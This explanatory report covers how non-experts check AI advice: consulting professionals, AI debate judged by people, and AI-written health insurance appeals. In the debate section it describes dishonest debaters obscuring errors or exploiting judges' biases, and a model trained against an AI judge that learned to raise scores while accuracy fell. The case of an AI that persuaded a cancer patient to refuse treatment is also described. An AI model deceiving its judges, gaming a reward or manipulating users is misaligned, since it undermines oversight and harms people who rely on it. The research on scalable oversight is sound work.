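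### Asking a professional

Professionals can ask for missing facts and examine the patient or read the whole lease. They also bear some responsibility for their advice, though they make mistakes too. For most people, the main obstacles to consulting one are cost, delay and limited access.

Doctors are usually the easiest of the three professions to reach. In Britain, seeing a family doctor is free, but it may take months to see a specialist. In the United States, the cost depends on the patient's insurance. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, helps pay for a second opinion before non-emergency surgery, and for a third if the first two differ. Someone who may be having a stroke or heart attack should call an ambulance immediately, without seeking a second opinion or comparing chatbots.

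Access to free tax help in the United States depends on income and the kind of problem. Low Income Taxpayer Clinics represent people in disputes with the IRS for free or for a small fee. Someone who only wants to know whether they can claim a deduction is more likely to get help from a volunteer program that prepares simple returns, mostly during the filing season. People who earn too much for these services, or whose returns are too complicated, generally have to pay an accountant.

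Legal help is often the hardest to get. In a 2022 report cited by Owens and colleagues, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. In England and Wales, a 2012 law removed or limited legal aid for many disputes over housing, welfare benefits and family matters, and some areas now have no legal aid providers. A tenant in one of these areas may have to respond to an eviction notice before finding anyone who can advise on it.

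Most chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had other sources of help. A charity adviser or a law librarian may be able to resolve a disagreement between two chatbots, especially one about whether a rule exists or is still in force.

A specific disagreement can also make professional help cheaper. Some lawyers offer limited help, such as reviewing one letter or answering one question for a fixed fee. The tenant with the dog could ask whether the landlord's spoken permission counts when the lease requires changes in writing. Answering that question takes much less of a lawyer's time than handling the whole eviction.

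### Bringing the AI's answer along

Little research seems to have measured what happens when a patient or client brings an AI's answer to a consultation. The answer could save time by giving the professional a specific claim to confirm or reject. It could also mislead them, as the planted errors misled physicians in Qazi's study. A doctor who first hears that a chatbot suggested migraine may ask fewer questions about other causes of a headache.

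A sensible precaution is to describe the symptoms or hand over the documents first, let the professional form a view, and then mention the chatbot's answer. Hiding the answer altogether would be a mistake, because the professional could not correct any errors in it, and it may include something they missed.

A correct second opinion also does no good if the person rejects it. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a blood cancer. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse, so he refused it. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the AI had cited and misrepresented, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment. He eventually relented, but too late, and he died of the cancer.

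One case cannot show how often this happens, but few patients will get a better check than one by the researchers whose study their chatbot relied on. Always deferring to the doctor is not a complete answer either, because AI systems now outperform physicians on some difficult cases. When the doctor and the chatbot disagree, the patient can ask the doctor which symptom or test result rules out the chatbot's diagnosis. If the doctor names one, the patient can check whether the chatbot had that information. If the doctor cannot, and the decision is serious and can wait, the patient has a good reason to see another doctor.

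## Having two AIs argue before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. People have judged factual claims more accurately after such debates, but they still made many mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested the method on people with legal, tax or medical questions of their own.

### Why refuting may be easier than lying

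*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, and the opponent can refute it by pointing out a single flaw that the judge can see.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one AI recommends a vacation in Alaska and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler only has to decide this last point in dispute, rather than compare the two places in every respect.

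The same approach can reduce checking a large calculation to checking one small part of it. Suppose an AI claims that a self-employed person's 1,024 receipts add up to $50,000, when the true total is $48,000. Its opponent asks for separate totals for the first and last 512 receipts. If those add up to $50,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. They repeat the process on that half. After ten halvings a single receipt remains, and the taxpayer can read the amount on it. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers.

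They also explain the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle the class of problems called NP. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge for enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In practice, debaters miss things and judges can get even the last step wrong.

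### A debate about a dog

The tenant whose landlord said a dog was fine and then threatened eviction could give two AIs the lease and ask whether the landlord can still enforce the pet clause.

In the first round, the AI on the tenant's side argues that the landlord gave permission. The AI on the landlord's side quotes a clause allowing changes to the lease only in writing, and many tenants would probably give up at that point.

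In the second round, the tenant's AI replies that the permission did not change the lease. It quotes the pets clause, which bans animals "without the landlord's consent" and does not require the consent to be in writing. The landlord's AI would need to find such a requirement elsewhere in the lease, but the lease does not contain one.

In the third round, the landlord's AI argues that the landlord may deny having agreed. The lease doesn't show whether the landlord agreed. The tenant knows what the landlord said, but needs a text message or a witness to prove it.

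The debate has reduced a question of contract law to the wording of one clause and the evidence for one conversation, and the tenant can look into both. But if the clause had simply banned pets, the tenant's AI would have had to argue that the tenant relied on the landlord's promise. English courts sometimes hold people to such promises, but when a lease requires changes to be in writing, the tenant needs more than a spoken promise. Deciding whether this tenant has enough would take legal judgment, so the tenant would have to guess which AI was right.

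### Early experiments

Most early experiments with human judges used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not, to imitate the gap between an expert and a non-expert. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results from longer debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong.

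But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. In 46% of the judges' errors in the human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of these errors, the judge had ended the debate too early for the debaters to answer the judge's final reasoning.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues similarly had AIs debate about texts the judges could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AIs as judges instead of humans. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But on tasks without a hidden text,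 debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote something that the judge could not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments. A tenant who hasn't read the whole lease could still benefit from having the relevant clauses quoted.

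### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to medicine, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which had sources to cite and answered their questions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

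Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views did much better after a debate than after a consultancy (71% versus 56%). Skeptics improved with both, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

When a single AI argued for the wrong side to people who had started with the right answer, they ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions. Across all consultancy sessions, people rejected the AI's position 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right.

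*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. The comparison is useful, but the consultant in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often. At the rates just given, people listening to a single AI that was right 90% of the time would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the single AI were right about 70% of the time.

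Those rates might change if errors were rarer, but a debate with assigned sides always has one AI arguing for the wrong answer, however accurate the AIs are.

### The 2026 experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. In five experiments, they collected 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs.

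Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether humans had built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading three rounds of debate, with up to 100 words per turn, they chose again. They could not question the debaters, but people in the consultancy group could question the consultant.

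The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the false general belief. The table shows the share of correct answers to the specific question and average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Procedure | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
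| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one, which is 35% of those who started out wrong and 11% of those who started out right. With consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. This difference is the study's best evidence that debate helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

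The final accuracy is less impressive. After the debate, 39 of the 92 people were still wrong. Their accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, since the plausible range for a group this small runs from about 47% to 67%. The gap between 57.6% and consultancy's 48.8% could also be due to chance. The debate group started below 50% because the researchers wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general beliefs, so about half of its improvement only brought it up to the level of guessing.

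Judges' starting beliefs made a large difference to their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with the false one. A public with fewer misconceptions would therefore score higher. At these rates, overall accuracy would be about 65% if 80% of the judges had started from the true belief.

Judges' confidence rose most with consultancy, which did not improve their accuracy. Confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy after a debate. In the pooled debate and deliberation data, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right only 74% of the time.

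The participants would probably have done much better by asking a good AI for the answer. When Carro and colleagues gave AI models the same pairs of statements before any debate, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Someone who wants to know a settled fact therefore has little reason to stage a debate about it. Reading the debates didn't reliably make AI judges more accurate either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

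### Juries

The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from simulated groups of three in which more confident members' votes counted for more. The researchers afterwards grouped people from three of the experiments who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted.

Individuals in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Weighted voting raised this to 65.3%, a gain of only about four points, and a simple majority vote added about one. Comparing 65.3% with the 57.6% from the single-judge experiment therefore overstates the benefit of voting.

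In theory, a vote should do better than that. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 67% of the time. But people in real groups often share misconceptions. With weighted voting, groups were right 86% of the time when most members started from the true general belief, and 44% of the time when most started from the false one. A patient who asks two relatives to help judge a debate gains little if all three believe the same myth.

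In a separate experiment, small groups discussed the question for up to ten minutes after reading the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. It is therefore better for family members to write down their verdicts before discussing them.

### Tangled arguments

A dishonest debater may win by making an argument too long or complicated to refute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, full of terms the judge has never seen. They reply that the debaters can keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a step the judge understands, as with the receipts.

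Debate between two AIs works only if the honest one can find the faulty step in the other's argument. An AI might detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the error among hundreds of plausible steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different procedure for this problem, in which one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second AI therefore does not have to identify the exact flaw.

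The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete working version of such a debate with language models. They reported problems with the incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a simpler way to keep arguments short. In their experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same holds for people, a user could ask a second chatbot for its strongest objection to an answer instead of running a full debate.

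### Debaters who play on the judge's biases

People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. A debater could exploit this by telling a tenant that landlords always cheat, or a taxpayer that the tax authority never bothers with small sums. Knowing about the judge also helps a debater persuade them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that the model was more persuasive when it had personal details about the person it was arguing with. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations may have many such details.

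The usual reply is that the opponent can use the same details and expose the manipulation. Rahman and colleagues tested part of this with AI judges playing the roles of their human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3% when neither did. Personal details did not seem to favor the liar, though an AI playing a skeptic may be easier to reason with than a human skeptic.

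Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) adds some evidence from training language models in mathematics using an AI judge's verdicts. When a single model trained this way, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, so the model was learning to get high scores rather than correct answers. When two models debated during training, accuracy improved along with the scores. These results may not carry over to people judging legal, tax or medical advice, because the judge was an AI and mathematical answers are either right or wrong.

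Neither result shows that debate overcomes a human judge's bias. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters did not know what the judges believed, and people with false beliefs were still wrong more often than right at the end. Irving and colleagues suggested combining several judges' votes to reduce belief bias, but the jury results show that this does little when most judges share the belief.

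### When the critic knows no more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested five combinations of AI models. In three, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and adding it had no effect. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a critic that cannot recognize errors can do little to help the judge.

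This is probably a smaller obstacle for the public than for AI judges. A current chatbot has far more knowledge of tax law than most taxpayers do, so it will usually judge an answer better, except when the question depends on the taxpayer's own circumstances.

The judge also has to check the critic's objections rather than trust them. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the AI judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic joined, and treated its disagreement as testimony. People might well do the same, since they readily follow a single AI. The critic should therefore quote the rule it relies on and name the fact that changes the answer, so that the user can check both.

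### Private facts and questions with no single answer

The early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. With personal advice, the user often knows the facts and the AIs don't. Two AIs could not settle whether a landlord should claim the £1,000 allowance without knowing what the landlord had spent on the property. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

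Debate might still help by showing users which of their facts matter. An AI arguing against the allowance has a good reason to ask about expenses. In the aspirin example, an AI arguing for the drug would have reason to mention the exception for people with cardiovascular disease, which might remind a patient of an old scan. This would help with the hardest check, whether a source applies to the person's own case. None of the human experiments measured this benefit, because their questions were all about stories or general facts rather than the judge's own situation.

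Many practical questions also have no single right answer. A tenant's decision to accept a $2,000 settlement depends on how much risk they can bear, and a patient's decision to have surgery now or wait depends partly on what they value. Two AIs can set out the reasons for each choice, but accuracy is not the right measure of success here.

Diagnoses are also difficult to debate because they often rest on several weak signs that are convincing only together. Refuting one sign does not refute the diagnosis, but a patient may think it does. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, but concede that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

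Of the three fields, tax seems to suit debate best. The rules are public, the taxpayer usually has the records, and many disputes depend on a figure or a condition that the taxpayer can look up. Debate is also promising for disputes over the wording of a contract or statute. It is not promising for predicting how a court will apply a vague standard, or for weighing up symptoms that only a physical examination could clarify.

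Experiments with AI debate in law, tax and medicine have so far not used non-expert judges. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued both sides of real appeals, but the judges were also AIs. The original courts had been divided on these cases, so the study measures how easily arguments sway an AI judge rather than how often it finds the right answer.

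*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a diagnostic system with an "Angel" agent, which argues against dismissing serious conditions too soon, and a "Devil" agent, which argues that minor findings don't matter. The two agents refine a list of diagnoses, but no patient or other non-expert judges between them. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses medical uses among others, notes that current benchmarks test isolated tasks such as extracting arguments, not whether a person and an AI decide better together than either would alone.

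A useful trial would give people cases that resemble their own problems, in which only they know some of the important facts. It would also need to compare debate with asking one good chatbot that makes errors at its normal rate. Debate could beat a consultant that is wrong half the time without beating the chatbot people already use.

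## Using AI to appeal a health insurer's refusal

Americans who appeal a health insurer's refusal often succeed, but most refusals go unchallenged. AI services now write appeals for $50 or less. No published study seems to show that their letters win more often than letters written by patients or doctors, so the services probably help mainly by getting more people to appeal.

### How insurers refuse treatment

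American health insurers can refuse coverage before or after treatment. Many treatments need prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before it will cover them. The doctor's office usually sends the request, with records meant to show that the patient needs the treatment. The insurer can also refuse to pay a claim after treatment, when the patient may already owe the bill.

The best figures on prior authorization come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of people in Medicare. Nearly all members need approval for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

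Insurers use some software to approve routine requests almost immediately and other software to predict how long a patient will need care, and that prediction can influence when the insurer reviews the case. Since January 2026, Medicare itself has been testing AI in prior authorization in six states, for services such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

The national figures do not separate refusals that involved AI from other refusals, so they show how appeals work in general rather than how well people contest AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using AI.

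### The stages of appeal

The reason for the refusal determines what an appeal has to prove. GetMyYes, a company that sells appeal packets, includes a sample refusal letter in *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step*. The reason given in the letter is "Service not certified", which the company explains as meaning that nobody asked for approval in advance. Medical studies would not fix that, but a late request for approval from the doctor might. If the insurer wants the patient to try a cheaper drug first, the appeal should show that the patient has already tried it or cannot safely take it.

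Most patients can ask for their claim file, the records the insurer used to make its decision. According to ProPublica's *Claim File Helper*, the insurer should send it within 30 days. Some patients have won after getting recordings of phone calls in which the insurer's staff introduced errors into their cases.

The first stage is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. People with marketplace or employer plans generally have 180 days to file one. The insurer must then decide within 30 days if the treatment has not happened yet, 60 days if it has, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. Someone who did not make the first decision must review the appeal.

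If the insurer upholds a refusal that depended on medical judgment, the patient can usually request an external review within four months. An independent organization then has up to 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and its decision binds the insurer.

Members of Medicare Advantage plans have 65 days to appeal a refusal. If the plan upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. But a patient whose coverage in a nursing facility is about to end must request a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage stops.

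External reviewers also make mistakes. Moneywise quotes a statement about a patient whose first reviewer, a physician, overlooked the diagnosis in the medical records. A second reviewer found it and approved the drug.

### How few people appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part, or about 380,000.

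Some of those 3.6 million patients may have got the treatment after their doctor sent a new request, and others may have accepted an alternative. The figures do not show how many went without care.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims refused after treatment under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that were appealed. Only 5% of the stated reasons for refusal concerned medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as missing information or duplicate claims, and a patient has little to gain from appealing the refusal of a duplicate.

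Surveys suggest that people appeal more often than insurers' figures indicate. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of privately insured adults in which 21% reported a refusal in their family in the past year, and about half of those appealed. The insurers' figures count every refused claim, including many that patients never noticed, whereas people answering a survey probably remember the refusals that mattered to them.

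Many people do not know that they can appeal. Healthcare Brew's *This startup is appealing insurance denials on patients’ behalf* (2024) reports an earlier survey in which people also said they had no time or did not know whom to contact. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

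### Whether most refusals are wrong

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal a refusal when the treatment matters a lot and the evidence is good, so the 80.7% reversal rate on appeal doesn't show that about four in five of all refusals are wrong.

The 380,000 reversals are only 9% of all refusals. The insurers were wrong about 9% of the time if every unappealed refusal was correct, and about 98% of the time if all the unappealed refusals would have been reversed on appeal. Most refusals were wrong only if at least 46% of the unappealed ones were.

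Two patterns suggest that many good cases go unappealed. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but insurers still reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases, the additional appeals should have failed more often. Insurers with lower appeal rates also do not always have higher reversal rates. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%), although it is unusual in running its own hospitals. Neither pattern is conclusive, because the kinds of treatment refused may differ between years and insurers.

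A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. If the doctor's office forgot a test result and sent it with the appeal, the insurer could have been right both times, though the patient still had to wait.

KFF's figures combine appeals by patients with appeals by their doctors, so the reversal rate doesn't measure patients' skill. But it does show that patients, doctors or both are choosing cases well. Reviewers in Medicare Advantage look at about 1.2 appeals for each refusal they reverse, compared with about three for marketplace claims refused after treatment. In the earlier example, where a person referred doubtful AI answers to a checker, the checker made 5.5 checks for each error found.

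### The lower figures for 2025

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses data that insurers first had to publish in March 2026. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. Insurers reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes through private plans, and 43% in the federal marketplace.

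The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage does not mean that insurers became stricter, because the 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out drugs and urgent requests. Insurers may also have counted different levels of appeal, because the government seems to have clarified only in early 2026 that they should include external reviews.

The method of averaging may matter as well. The older figure is all reversals divided by all appeals, while the newer one is an average of insurers' reversal rates, weighted by membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One gets 9,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, and the other gets 1,000 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Real insurers' rates differ about this much. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appeals and Kaiser reversed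 40%.

The difference between Medicare Advantage and the other programs may be real. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at appeals because every refusal they uphold automatically goes to an outside reviewer. In the marketplace, patients have to request an external review themselves, and they did so for only about 4% of upheld refusals in 2024.

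### How AI services write an appeal

Claimable, a company co-founded by the British physician Warris Bokhari, charges about $50 for an appeal. The patient uploads the refusal letter and answers questions about their case. According to Claimable, the finished appeal has three parts. The first describes how the refusal has affected the patient's health, life and finances. The second makes the clinical case for the treatment, using medical studies, guidelines and earlier appeals. The third applies the plan's policies and local law, and asks the insurer for specific details of its decision.

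To prevent hallucinated citations, Claimable restricts its language model to a selected collection of studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. As a result, in April 2026 it could automate appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. A general chatbot will write about any condition, but the patient has to check its citations.

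Counterforce Health offers a similar service free to patients. It searches the patient's policy for the best argument and looks for support in medical journals and past decisions by insurance reviewers, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. Past decisions can be useful because they supply wording that has already persuaded a reviewer. Unell gives the example of an insurer that refuses to cover an MRI scan until the patient has had an X-ray. If a California regulator had overturned such a refusal, an AI could reuse the regulator's reasoning.

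Both services also put pressure on insurers. Counterforce sends copies of appeals to state regulators, and Claimable sometimes writes to executives, politicians and journalists. An insurer that quickly reverses a refusal may therefore be responding more to this pressure than to the appeal's medical argument.

One case shows how hard it is to tell whether AI made the difference in an appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) describes a 30-year-old golf caddy who had taken Remicade for Crohn's disease, a painful bowel condition, since he was 12. When his insurance changed in January 2026, UnitedHealthcare wanted him to try cheaper drugs. In what appears to be the same case, PYMNTS reports that the insurer reversed its refusal the day it received the AI-written letter. But the patient's 18 years of successful treatment would be strong evidence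 no matter who wrote the letter.

Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers, which gain a sale when an appeal succeeds. The patient usually wants the drug too, but a company with such deals has little reason to point out that the insurer's cheaper alternative might work just as well.

### Claimable's success rate

About 4,000 patients had used Claimable by April 2026, and insurers had reversed about three in four of their refusals, according to Awesome Capital (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. The table compares that reversal rate with the official rates.

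| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals at least partly successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, before treatment, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Federal marketplace, before treatment, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Federal marketplace, after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
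| Claimable users | All | About 75% |

Claimable's rate is far above the marketplace figures and close to those for Medicare Advantage, but none of the rows is a fair comparison. Many of Claimable's cases concern drugs, which the 2025 figures leave out.

Claimable's users are also a selected group. They care enough about the treatment to pay $50, and most presumably have a doctor who supports them. An early version of the company's website limited the service to autoimmune conditions and migraine, and to refusals from the past 180 days. The company also checks each case before accepting it, so patients with weak cases or missed deadlines may never enter its statistics.

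Claimable produced about 1,280 additional reversals if its 4,000 users would have won 43% of their appeals without it, and none if they would have won 75% anyway. Researchers can't tell from the success rate which figure is closer to the truth. To find out, they would have to randomly assign patients with similar refusals to use either a Claimable letter or one that they or their doctor wrote.

Claimable's reported success rate fell from 85% in IBTimes UK's *Claimable* (2025) to 80% in Mosbergen's *Warris Bokhari* (2026). The company may have taken on harder cases as it added conditions, which would show how much the rate depends on case selection, or the two figures may have been counted differently.

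Even if an AI letter is no better than one the patient would have written, it can help someone who would otherwise not have appealed. That person's chance of success rises from zero to perhaps a third or more. If AI had led people to appeal another 100,000 of the Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and only half of those appeals had succeeded, insurers would have approved at least part of the treatment in 50,000 more cases. A useful study would measure how many people who use these services would not have appealed without them.

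Insurers can respond by using more AI themselves. The law professor Jennifer Oliva warns of an "AI arms race", according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Bokhari replies that insurers have to give appeals to a human reviewer with the right specialty, so a person reviews what the patient wrote with AI. The patient's advantage will shrink if reviewers get so many long, well-written letters that they rely on software to summarize them.

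### Reasons for refusals and review by clinicians

Since January 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization. If the insurer names the test result or treatment history it found missing, the doctor or an AI service can address that point instead of arguing that the treatment is generally good. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal marketplace, but not employer plans. It also does not apply to drugs, which many of the AI services' users are trying to get.

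The same rule cut the deadline for deciding ordinary requests in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care from 14 days to seven. The available appeal statistics predate both changes, so they cannot show whether getting specific reasons for a refusal helps patients win.

Several states require a clinician to make the decision to refuse care. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas prohibits insurers from using automated systems to make such refusals, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually.

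These laws leave out many patients. States generally cannot regulate plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers insured through their jobs. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, though Medicare separately requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review refusals made on medical grounds.

Requiring a clinician to make the decision does not guarantee a careful review. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that Cigna's doctors approved every refusal, but did so in batches through a system called PxDx, at about one claim per second. Physicians who spend longer may still follow a wrong recommendation, as Qazi's experiments with planted errors showed. A patient who suspects a cursory review can ask for the claim file, which may show who reviewed the case and what they read.

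### The lawsuits and the insurers' reply

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old member of a UnitedHealth plan, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023.

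The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the figure comes from the complaint, which also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, that would be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with almost no evidence about the other 9,980 patients.

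Other evidence against the company does not depend on appeals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind it. Potter adds that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. The increase in refusals could also mean that the insurer had previously approved too much care, but such a narrow target would leave little room for clinical judgment.

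UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses care. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company argues that the tool helps staff plan a patient's discharge and decide when to review the case. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company also defends prior authorization as a way to prevent unnecessary care and control costs, which Congress wanted private Medicare plans to do.

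Even on this account, the tool could affect refusals indirectly. It helps set the date when a coordinator reviews a patient's case, and after an earlier review the insurer could stop paying sooner. The patients' lawyers are trying to find out whether that happened in practice.

In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The patients can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case is therefore about who made the decisions rather than whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was for and how the company rewarded staff. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code or underlying data.

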